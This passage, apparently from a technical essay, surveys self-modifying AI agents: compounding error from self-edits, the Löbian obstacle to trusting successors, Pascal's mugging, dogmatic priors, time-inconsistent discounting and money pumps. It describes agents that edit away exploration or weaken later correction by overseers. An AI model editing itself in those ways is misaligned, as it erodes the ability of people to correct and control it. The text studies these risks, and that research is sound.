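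Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. They imagine a chain of policies, each of which selects the next. With the numbers above, the first 66 earn the full 1 per step and all later ones earn 0. Discounted to the start, the lost utility is $10\times0.9^{66}$, or just under 0.01, so the agent that sets up the chain stays within its permitted error even though it loses all the remaining utility at step 67.

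A bad self-modification is dangerous because it also impairs the agent that will make the next one. Tětek and colleagues assume that an imperfect agent that doesn't modify itself will stay within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation, at every step. This assumption doesn't cover the agent's modified successors, and a careless successor may create an even more careless one.

This contrast depends on how the unedited agent works. It makes sense if the agent reasons afresh at each step with the same precision, as a program with an intact search routine might. But an unedited agent could also follow a fixed policy of behaving well for 66 steps and badly afterwards. For an agent that carries out one long plan from the start, self-modification therefore doesn't make the worst case any worse.

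Greater precision delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 89 instead of step 67. Greater patience delays it longer. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the ceiling is 100 and the bound reaches it at step 918. But wrong beliefs also do more harm to a patient agent, because it relies on longer forecasts. At that γ, the worst-case loss from wrong beliefs is 99.5 out of 100, and the careless user of the machine loses about 66.

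### How much depends on the assumptions

These are worst cases, and typical agents may do much better. Tětek and colleagues also calculated the expected loss from random errors of knowledge in environments chosen to bring those errors out. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the expected loss is 0.05 for errors in the utility function and about 0.11 for errors in beliefs. They have no such result for imperfect choice, where it would be most useful. An agent whose errors are usually tiny, and rarely occur when it chooses a successor, might last far longer than 67 steps.

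The agent might also fail sooner, because the bound on imperfect choice applies to an average over everything the agent might observe. Suppose an observation has a 0.001 chance of occurring at the first step, and the agent appoints a successor that will act as badly as possible if it occurs. The expected loss is about 0.009, which is within the permitted error. But if the observation occurs, the agent loses everything from the second step on.

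The model also lets the agent make any change at any time. The bounds still hold for an agent with fewer ways to edit itself, though it may never approach them. Tětek and colleagues suspect that, given long enough in a complex environment, an agent could turn a limited ability to edit itself into an almost unlimited one. In both models, the agent is also outside its environment, an assumption Demski and Garrabrant call "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency*. It changes itself only through special actions whose effects it knows, whereas a real program might change itself through the side effects of ordinary actions.

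Nobody corrects the agent in Tětek's model. In practice, human overseers or a rule for reverting to archived earlier versions might interrupt a chain of bad edits. Tětek and colleagues treat their result as a reason for more research on systems that accept correction. Knowing how imprecise its choices are might also help the agent by making it more reluctant to edit itself, but they point out that its reasoning about this would be subject to the same error.

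The growth comes entirely from discounting. If designers really care less about the distant future, the loss is at most 0.01 by the standard they hold at the start. The result is more worrying if they care about later steps just as much and discount only because long-range planning takes too much computation. Without discounting, over a fixed number of steps, a loss at step 67 would count in full at step 1, so an agent within 0.01 of the best plan could not accept a large loss there. But staying within 0.01 of the best plan is much harder over a thousand steps than over ten. Tětek and colleagues leave the undiscounted case to future work. They use exponential discounting because, unlike hyperbolic discounting, it keeps preferences consistent over time.

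### Trusting a successor's proofs

One possible remedy is to require the agent to prove that an edit is safe before making it. The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied how agents that rely on proof could trust similar successors, which is known as tiling. The simplest version of their theory ran into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle.

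Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all of the successor's future actions in advance, because a useful successor may find actions the agent never thought of. So the agent needs a general principle that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, published in 1955, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves φ, then φ is true" only if $T$ already proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can trust itself only about statements it already proves. A system that trusted itself about every statement, including $0=1$, would therefore prove that $0=1$.

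An agent may be able to approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but each generation can then prove less than the one before. So an agent that starts with a good goal, accurate beliefs and perfect choices could still lose ability through self-revision.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) offers a partial solution in which the successor may think but not act. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The problem becomes much harder if the successor has to act.

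The obstacle extends beyond agents that work by formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and presents two logics that avoid this. Limited computing power does not automatically remove the obstacle either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends Löb's theorem to agents with bounded resources.

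How often the obstacle would matter in practice is less clear. Programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no method can settle every question about every program. An agent might be able to check the edits it cares about in the same way. The argument for requiring proof is that small risks add up over many edits. If an agent relying on ordinary reasoning accepts one harmful edit in every million, it will accept about a thousand over a billion edits.

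### Trust without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues took this as the starting point for their theorems. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a related possibility, a method for turning arguments into revisable estimates. If an agent using such a method learned that a good argument for a conclusion existed, it could change its estimate without seeing the argument, and Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this.

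Demski and colleagues also prove a more ambitious result about an updateless agent that chooses one response at a time, without knowing exactly what it will choose in other situations, instead of fixing its whole policy in a single calculation. This agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if, among other assumptions, each edit changes only one response and the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself. To see how coordination can fail, suppose the agent must press a button twice, with its memory of the first press wiped. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it would do better to edit itself into an agent that plans both presses together.

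The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how valuable its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent that knows its choices sometimes fall short can't assume this, so the theorem doesn't rule out the growing losses that Tětek and colleagues describe. Demski and colleagues expect that better theorems will still need some limits on self-modification, because an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is if it never sees all the consequences. Demski's *understanding trust project update* describes an incremental improvement in the 2025 paper *Communication & Trust*, which considers that any action may disrupt the agent's computation. Earlier theorems treated self-modifying actions as a separate class with certain effects.

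An agent that judges edits by their results on limited data can also do itself lasting damage by choosing one that enlarges the set of hypotheses it can represent. A larger set can fit more accidental patterns, much as a flexible enough curve can pass through any ten points and still fail to predict the eleventh. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that learning guarantees that hold for any data source survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the hypotheses the agent's editing rule could ever lead it to consider. Without such a limit, edits can weaken later correction in the way that *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes.

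This condition concerns the whole series of edits an agent might make, so testing each edit for better performance is not enough. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models an agent whose underlying AI model stays fixed while its other parts change, and it treats writing the next modification as a separate task from serving users. An edit could therefore improve the agent's service to users while making it worse at writing later modifications, and a test on user tasks alone would miss the damage. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends rechecking guarantees whenever the mechanism that selects successors changes. It leaves open how well goals and behavioural limits will hold up when agents based on language models revise and reuse that mechanism over long series of updates.

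## Pascal's mugging and errors held in values and starting beliefs

An agent could foresee the effects of every edit, choose perfectly among them, and still behave in ways that most people find absurd, because the fault is in its utility function or its prior. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff persuades an expected utility maximiser to hand over its money. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of simulated people. (Counterfactual mugging, which concerns paying up after losing a coin toss, is a different problem.)

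Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaced the threat with an offer. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he promises to reward Pascal by magic the next day if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal gives this a chance of one in 10 quadrillion. The contents of his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, so Pascal can't blame the paradoxes of infinity, as critics of the original Pascal's Wager about eternal life in heaven often do.

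### Why the agent rejects the repair

Suppose an agent loses 5 units of utility by paying a mugger who promises $10^{15}$ units in return, and the agent assigns a probability of $10^{-12}$ to his delivering them. The expected return is $10^{15}\times10^{-12}=1{,}000$ units, for a net gain of 995. Now suppose the agent considers a successor that refuses muggers but is otherwise the same. It judges this successor by its present utility function and prior, so it expects the successor to save 5 units but forgo 1,000 at each mugging, and it rejects the repair.

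Editing the prior looks no better to the agent. A successor with a credence of $10^{-15}$ would refuse to pay because it would expect a return of only 1, but the agent expects that successor to lose 995 as well. It also expects the successor's forecasts to be less accurate, since any agent expects its own credence to be the most accurate. Yudkowsky points out that an agent with a prior wants its successors to have either the same prior or the result of updating it on evidence. Learning more about the world might therefore leave the agent just as easy to mug.

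A bounded utility function solves the problem for agents that already have one. If no outcome can be worth more than a million units, the same credence makes the mugger's promise worth a millionth of a unit, and he can't improve his offer by naming a bigger number. (He could still succeed with a more believable story, because a credence above five in a million would justify paying 5.)

But an uncapped agent has no reason to adopt the cap. A capped successor would turn down a bargain that the uncapped agent values at 995, and would be indifferent between a sure million and a sure billion. A capped agent likewise has no reason to remove its cap, because by its values an uncapped successor would waste almost 5 units on every mugger. Neither agent would revise itself into the other, so each design is reflectively stable with respect to the other.

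Under the usual formal priors, the agent's credence falls as the promise grows, but not fast enough to offset it. These priors make a hypothesis less probable the more information it takes to describe, and a number can grow much faster than its description. Changing $10^{15}$ to $10^{99}$ multiplies the promise by $10^{84}$ without adding a character. Yudkowsky considered a prior that also penalises hypotheses for the computing time and memory they would require, but he worried that this was a hack, since it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

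### When a policy of refusing pays

The agent might have its own reason to refuse the mugger if people make threats only because threats work. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) argues that the threat version of the problem disappears for someone who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail.

How well a commitment to refuse works depends on how many threats it prevents. Suppose a mugger demands 5 units. The agent has a credence of $10^{-12}$ that he will destroy $10^{15}$ units if it refuses, and is sure he will do nothing if it pays. An agent that always pays loses 5 units per threat. An agent that always refuses has an expected loss of 1,000 units per threat, but muggers who know it will refuse may not threaten it. If none do, it loses nothing, and the original agent should approve a successor that refuses.

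If one mugger in a hundred makes the threat anyway, perhaps out of spite, the refusing agent expects to lose 10 units where the paying agent would have lost 5. Refusing is better only if it deters more than 99.5 per cent of threats. If the muggers threaten $10^{18}$ units with the same credibility, it has to deter more than 99.9995 per cent. An agent can therefore correct itself this way, but only if refusing deters almost every threat, and the percentage it must deter rises with the stakes.

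It also does little against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. A policy of refusing such offers would discourage frauds and save 5 units each time. But it would also give up the tiny chance of dealing with an honest magician, which the agent values at 1,000 units.

Sometimes nobody controls the chance of a large payoff. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a mugger who asks for a drink in a pub and relies on realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect humanity's long-term future. Or suppose an experiment costs 5 units and has a $10^{-12}$ chance of revealing an energy source worth $10^{15}$. A policy of ignoring long shots can't change the laws of physics, so an agent with that policy loses an expected 995 units by its own estimate.

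### Losing repeatedly without regret

An agent that repeatedly pays a Pascal's mugger appears to be exploited, which might seem to give it a reason to change. After a hundred muggings, it has lost 500 units and gained nothing. *Notes on Pascal's mugging* (Branwen, 2009) reports a general view that any system that can be exploited as a money pump is irrational and flawed.

But the agent doesn't see these payments as losses. Omohundro's traveller, who pays to go from Memphis to New York to Chicago and back, is certain to end up worse off by his own values. The mugging victim might end up vastly better off, and it considers each payment well worth the chance of that gain. By its own standard, it made the best available choice every time, and it would do the same again.

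Experience can lower the agent's credence in a mugger's promise without changing its behaviour. If a hundred broken promises reduce the credence from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-14}$, paying 5 units still has an expected return of 10, so the agent still pays. The next mugger can also offset the lower credence by promising a larger reward.

The agent may also consider the opposite possibility, that some hidden power will reward it for refusing. Yudkowsky notes that unless the two possibilities cancel exactly, the remaining difference will dominate the decision. For example, if the agent has a credence of $9\times10^{-13}$ that refusing will bring the same $10^{15}$ units, paying still has an advantage of 100 units before subtracting the price.

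A better reason to refuse is that the agent could spend the money on a more promising long shot. If spending 5 units on research has a $10^{-11}$ chance of yielding the same gain, its expected return is 10,000, and an agent that can afford only one of the two should ignore the mugger. This reasoning protects the agent from muggers, but tiny chances of huge gains still determine what it does.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe how far that preoccupation might go. They imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain, correctly, that nobody can achieve anything of infinite value. They can use their resources to build an extremely good finite utopia or to search for infinite value. If they prefer any chance of infinite value to every finite outcome, they will probably devote nearly everything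 to the search. They will continue even as they become more certain that it is hopeless, as long as they are not completely certain.

### When expected utilities do not exist

So far the agent has considered one large payoff at a time. If it considers infinitely many possibilities together, it may have no expected utilities to compare. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to gaining 2 units, 1/4 to losing 4, 1/8 to gaining 8, and so on. Its expected utility is then

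$$1-1+1-1+\cdots,$$

and the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that a similar breakdown affects agents with an unbounded utility function and a universal prior, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. His theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and that a program can find perceptions that guarantee as much utility as anyone cares to specify. The proof picks out a sequence of environments whose utilities grow too fast for their falling probabilities to compensate. Infinitely many of these environments add at least 1 to the total, so the total can't settle on a finite value. If utility has no upper limit, every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, every policy's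 expected utility is undefined. This remains true whatever the agent has observed, so gathering more evidence won't help.

Such an agent can't rank successors. Self-endorsement requires $V_a(a)\ge V_a(b)$, and if neither side has a value, the agent can't justify either staying as it is or changing. It calculated the expected loss of 995 units from refusing the mugger by considering only one hypothesis, and infinitely many others have larger stakes.

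The agent can recognise this as a flaw by its own standard, because it wants to compare its options and cannot. But that standard doesn't determine which replacement to choose. A real program might stop after a limited number of hypotheses, and its decision could then depend on where it stopped. In the series above, the total is 1 after any odd number of terms and 0 after any even number. The agent could still prefer a successor that does better in every possible environment, since this comparison requires no totals. A successor that refuses muggers would not qualify, because it does worse wherever the mugger is honest.

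De Blanc considers several changes that would avoid his result. The agent could consider fewer environments, use a utility function that no program can compute, or care about something other than its own perceptions. He likens an agent that cares only about its perceptions to a person who cares about their perception of their family instead of the family itself. The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. His earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) concludes that, in a similar setting, expected utilities converge for a computable utility function if and only if it is bounded. A designer can choose among these remedies in advance, but an agent that already can't compare its options by expected utility can't use expected utility to choose a remedy.

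As with Casper's doubling store of utility, there may be no best option even when utility is bounded. If acting at step $t$ yields $1-1/t$ and never acting yields 0, waiting one more step is always better. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar example and guarantees an optimal policy only for continuous utility functions, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make only a small difference.

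Bounds on utility also matter to outsiders evaluating a long line of self-designed AIs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs whose fitness converges on a maximum level. If average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness, the population's expected utility converges on the average utility at maximum fitness. Without a bound, even a small chance of one catastrophic program could drive expected utility towards minus infinity.

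### The case for and against fanaticism

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a flaw to accept a sure loss for a tiny chance of a huge gain. Fanaticism, also called recklessness, is the view that any sure gain is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough gain. Beckstead and Thomas show that this view is hard to avoid.

In one thought experiment, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives you 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of living for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, and you die that night.

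To avoid this result, you have to either refuse one of the trades, however much the devil raises the payoff, or accept that a series of improvements can end in something no better than the starting point. Beckstead and Thomas call the first response timidity. An agent with bounded utility is timid because once a payoff is close to the cap, no increase can make up for even a slight loss of probability.

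Timidity, in the form of bounded utility, can also favour long shots. If value has an upper limit, the importance of helping people now may depend on how much good there has already been in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, may therefore be better.

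Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument adds that such people may sometimes need arbitrarily precise probabilities to know which option is best.

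Another way to resist the devil is to ignore every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that ten years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways. If we count each way as a separate outcome, all of them may fall below the threshold, and we would have to ignore a 50% chance of ten good years.

One objection to fanaticism appeals to intuition. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) expects most people to prefer a certain century of happy life to a gamble with a one in $10^{100}$ chance of a still better life and immediate death otherwise. Intuitions about such numbers may be unreliable, but a more formal objection uses the St Petersburg gamble, which gives you a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so it is better than each of its possible outcomes,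 and you would trade whatever you won for a fresh ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face this problem even if they don't maximise expected utility, unless they sometimes deny that an option that turns out at least as well as another in every case is at least as good.

This objection matters for self-revision because an uncapped agent could foresee that no prize would satisfy it, and it might see this as a flaw by its own standard. But adopting a cap would mean giving up gains it values, so the objection gives the agent a reason to be uneasy without making the cap attractive.

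Tarsney defends a middle position and argues that bounded utility doesn't prevent fanatical choices about small changes in probability. An agent whose utility rises steadily up to a cap of a million would give up one certain unit of utility to raise its chance of the maximum from 49.9999 to 50.0001 per cent. Voting and efforts to prevent human extinction involve such small changes. Tarsney recommends allowing incomplete preferences, in which a person prefers neither the long shot nor the sure gain and doesn't regard them as equally good. An agent with such preferences wouldn't object to a successor that refuses muggers, so a single revision could end its willingness to pay. It also wouldn't object to a successor that always pays.

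In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek would let agents ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that fit only models of the world in which the agent has hardly any confidence. On this view, an agent may ignore a man who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic. But it should consider a warlord's offer to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now, because snow there is unlikely but fits what we know about weather. An agent that already accepted this principle could approve a successor that ignores promises of magic. An agent that counts every possibility in proportion to its probability would reject the principle for the same reason it rejects the cap.

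Doubt about which values are correct may not help either. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that handles such doubt by maximising expected utility and always goes along with a preference that some of its candidate theories share and none opposes. They show that any credence in an unbounded theory makes this agent fanatical. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.99 to capped values and 0.01 to uncapped ones. The mugger's promise is then worth about $0.01\times10^{15}\times10^{-12}=10$ units, so the agent still pays 5. They treat this result as a possible objection to handling moral doubt this way.

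### Beliefs that evidence cannot move

The mugging victim pays too much attention to a remote possibility, at least by most people's standards. The opposite error is to dismiss a real possibility, in the extreme case by giving it a credence of exactly zero. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. With a starting probability of $10^{-12}$, 15 independent observations that are each ten times likelier if the hypothesis is true would raise its probability to about 0.999.

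Setting an agent's credence in magic to zero protects it from muggers, but if magic were real, the agent could never find out. Self-revision doesn't help, because the agent is certain that a more open-minded successor would gain nothing by being able to discover the truth, so it has no reason to accept even a small loss for that ability. Keeping a small credence in a remote possibility, but ignoring it when making decisions, would avoid this problem.

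But starting beliefs can still lock an agent into a policy even when they give no possibility a probability of zero. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts from a universal prior, which gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and chooses the actions that maximise expected future reward. They proved that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects reasonable rewards. They called this a dogmatic prior.

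The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ. It adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent obeys the chosen policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobeying the policy leads to permanent disaster. While it obeys, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change this belief. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible future, it values disobeying at less than 0.01. It therefore keeps obeying as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.01.

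Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a version in which every environment has a much more probable twin that punishes deviation. The agent can learn which pair it is in, but as long as it obeys, it gets no evidence about which of the two environments it is in.

A dogmatic agent can still learn accurately about what it sees. Leike and Hutter note that its forecasts of its own rewards converge on the truth, so it sees no reason in its track record to suspect an error. Yet it may perform terribly. For example, if its policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, it will do worse than random guessing.

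An ordinary wrong belief is easier to correct because the agent loses little by testing it. Suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls on a machine with two levers. The left lever pays 0.4 per pull and the right pays 0.9, but the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the right lever pays only 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance that it pays 0.9. By the agent's estimate, trying the right lever ten times carries a 90 per cent chance of losing 3, an expected loss of 2.7. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the lever is good and that using it for all 1,000 pulls would gain 500, an expected gain of 50. The agent therefore tries the lever and discovers its mistake.

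Now suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that touching the right lever will end all its rewards. It expects to lose 396 units by testing this belief and to gain at most 6, even if the lever might yield 1 every time, so it never runs the test. It also rejects a successor without the belief, because it foresees that the successor would try the right lever.

The dogmatic prior is artificial, and Leike and Hutter call the universal machines behind it unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the machine can simulate an ordinary one using few extra bits doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior, since with ε at 0.01 the simulation takes at most 7. Even under this prior, the threat of permanent punishment won't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and an agent that expects very little reward from obeying has little to lose by disobeying.

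The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of disaster would then act on some other hypothesis about once in a hundred draws, which might be enough for it to try the right lever.

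But an agent that can edit itself may remove the exploration. Everitt and colleagues found that even an ordinary realistic agent has a reason to do this, and a dogmatic agent has a much stronger one because it expects exploration to lead to disaster. Designers could prevent the edit, but some environments do contain traps, and the agent can only find out whether its fear is justified by taking the risk. Leike and Hutter similarly note that BayesExp, an agent with built-in exploration, has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

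## Preferences that reverse over time or run in circles

Economists call an agent dynamically inconsistent when it makes a plan and later prefers to break it, although it has learned nothing unexpected. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced this inconsistency to the way people discount the future. An agent that can see itself abandoning its plans has a reason of its own to change, unlike someone who pays a Pascal's mugger and would do the same again.

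Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days, which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. On day 0 it can plan to take 60 units on day 10 or 100 units on day 12. It values the 60 at 60/11, or 5.5, and the 100 at 100/13, or 7.7, so it plans to wait for the 100. On day 10 the 60 units are available at once and count in full, while the 100 are still two days away and count as 33. The agent takes the 60. (The two rewards tie on day 8, at 20 each, and after that the smaller one is ahead.)

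An exponential discounter, like the agents in Tětek's model, does not have this problem. If its discount factor is 0.9 per day, it values the larger reward more on both day 0 (28 versus 21) and day 10 (81 versus 60). Each passing day raises both values in the same proportion, so their order can't change. Strotz proved that if discounting depends only on how far away a date is, only a constant rate guarantees that an agent will keep to its plans. The rate could still be wrong, which would cause the bounded losses that Tětek and colleagues calculated.

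### Impatience frozen at an arbitrary date

Now suppose the hyperbolic agent can rewrite itself on day 0. It judges possible successors by its present weights, which are 1 for day 0, 1/2 for day 1, 1/11 for day 10 and 1/13 for day 12. By these weights, the best successor is one that permanently keeps the same weight for each date. On day 10 this successor will still compare 60/11 with 100/13, so it will wait.

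Strotz distinguished between weighting a future pleasure by how far away it is and weighting it by its calendar date. Champagne next 26 September may matter less to you because the date is months away, or more because it is your birthday. Only the first weight changes as the date approaches. The rewrite replaces discounting by distance with discounting by calendar date, so the reversal disappears.

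But the successor still has the impatience that caused the reversal. It chooses 60 on day 0 over 100 on day 2. It also chooses 60 on day 1 over 100 on day 3, because it values them at 30 and 25. It waits for the larger reward only if the smaller one comes after day 2. Delaying a reward from day 0 to day 1 halves its value to the successor, while delaying it from day 100 to day 101 lowers its value by less than 1 per cent.

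Day 0 is special only because the agent happened to edit itself then. If it had edited itself on day 10, its successor would have taken the 60 that day and become patient a few days later. Each of these successors keeps to its plans and would reject the other's weights, so further revision won't correct the date.

Strotz noticed the same tendency in people who resolve to start saving next month. He trusted people to divide resources sensibly among years that were all some way off, and would have let them make binding plans as long as the plans took effect a couple of years later. A designer could likewise let the agent fix its weights only for dates at least two years away, where a day's delay reduces value by about 0.1 per cent. The agent would prefer to fix the weights for nearer dates too.

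### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Whether an agent wants to rewrite itself depends on how it plans. A naive chooser picks the plan that seems best now without considering whether it will follow that plan later. In the example, it expects to get the 100, so it sees no reason to rewrite itself, and then it takes the 60 on day 10.

A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. It expects to take the 60, which is worth 5.5 to it on day 0. A rewrite would secure something worth 7.7, so it would give up as much as 2.2 units on day 0 to be rewritten.

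A resolute chooser sticks to the plan it adopted even if it comes to prefer something else, so it gets the 100 without rewriting itself. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, paying to remove or penalise the alternatives may be needlessly roundabout. In an agent that can edit itself, though, resoluteness has to cover edits as well as outward acts. On day 10 the agent still values the 60 more highly, and if nothing stops it from deleting its resoluteness, it can do that and then take the 60.

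Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doubts that resoluteness is rational. An agent's preferences on day 10 should already include everything it cares about, including any wish to be steadfast, so if they still favour the 60, he thinks waiting would be irrational. One reply is that a resolute agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. Gustafsson answers that if an agent has to acquire new preferences to avoid a loss, the old ones still seem irrational. A sophisticated agent that can rewrite itself could agree with him and adopt the new preferences.

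### How a money pump works

Preferences can also run in a circle at a single time, like those of Omohundro's traveller. Gustafsson gives the example of an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 (B), because it pays a lot more. But the academic prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (C) to B, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers A to C for the same reason, which completes the circle.

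The dean can exploit this as follows.

1. The academic holds contract A and pays $20 to swap it for B.
2. The academic pays $20 to swap B for C.
3. The academic pays $20 to swap C for A.

The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

An academic who knows that there will be exactly three offers can avoid this version by working backwards from the last. At the third offer they would swap C for A, so accepting the second would leave them with A and less money. They prefer B to that, so they would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore gets them B for $20, which they are happy to pay. They stop trading there, though their preferences are still circular.

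With a different set of offers, the dean can get money even from an academic who looks ahead. The dean first offers to leave the academic alone with contract A for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for C, and if the academic refuses that too, to swap A for B, both for free. The academic would accept the last offer, because they prefer B to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between C and B, and the academic would take C. So refusing to pay the $20 leads to C. The academic prefers A to C even with $20 less, so they pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

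Working backwards usually relies on the doubtful assumption that the agent would keep choosing rationally even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that this problem doesn't arise if each choice the method recommends would end the sequence, as it does here.

### Which preference to drop

The academic can foresee this loss. Suppose they can also edit their preferences before meeting the dean. Reversing any one of the three preferences removes the circle, and each reversal leads to a different contract.

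| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first | Contract the academic ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | A, C, B | A |
| C over B | B, A, C | B |
| A over C | C, B, A | C |

The academic has to use their current preferences to compare these results, and those preferences rank A below B, B below C, and C below A. Whichever repair they make, they would therefore prefer to have made another. Their preferences among the repairs are as circular as their preferences among the contracts, so they have no neutral standpoint from which to choose a repair.

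The academic does have a reason to make some repair, because without one they will end up with A and $20 less, which is worse than A and presumably worse than B, though better than C. If they consider one edit at a time and make the first that improves on staying the same, they will therefore adopt either the first or the second ranking. Either one removes the circle and leaves them no reason to revise again, but the order in which they happen to consider the edits determines which ranking they adopt, and so what they will want from then on.

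They could also keep their circular preferences and resolve to refuse everything the dean offers. Like the first repair, this secures A at no cost. It wouldn't protect them from other people's offers, and refusing all trades would mean losing the good ones. But if money pumps are rare, a rule against the dean's offers alone may be enough.

Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone is likely to meet a money pump, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in. He is arguing about what rationality requires, and says he doesn't aim to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. But an agent deciding whether to edit itself has to consider how likely those effects are. If it expects never to meet a money pump, it may keep its circular preferences even if Gustafsson's argument is sound.

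### Gaps in preferences

Preferences can also be incomplete, like those Tarsney would allow. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have what he calls a preferential gap. You then can't be maximising expected utility, because that would make all your options comparable.

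These gaps can also cost you money. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. You swap both for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but you have lost a dollar.

Thornley's solution is never to choose an option you consider worse than one you turned down earlier. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you would keep the album. He shows that this rule never makes you act against your preferences, provided you know what offers are coming, can predict your own choices, and have transitive strict preferences (if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer X to Z). The last condition may be hard to meet. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that when preferences are incomplete, transitivity fails under any plausible decision theory that tells you not to prefer one option to another that never does worse.

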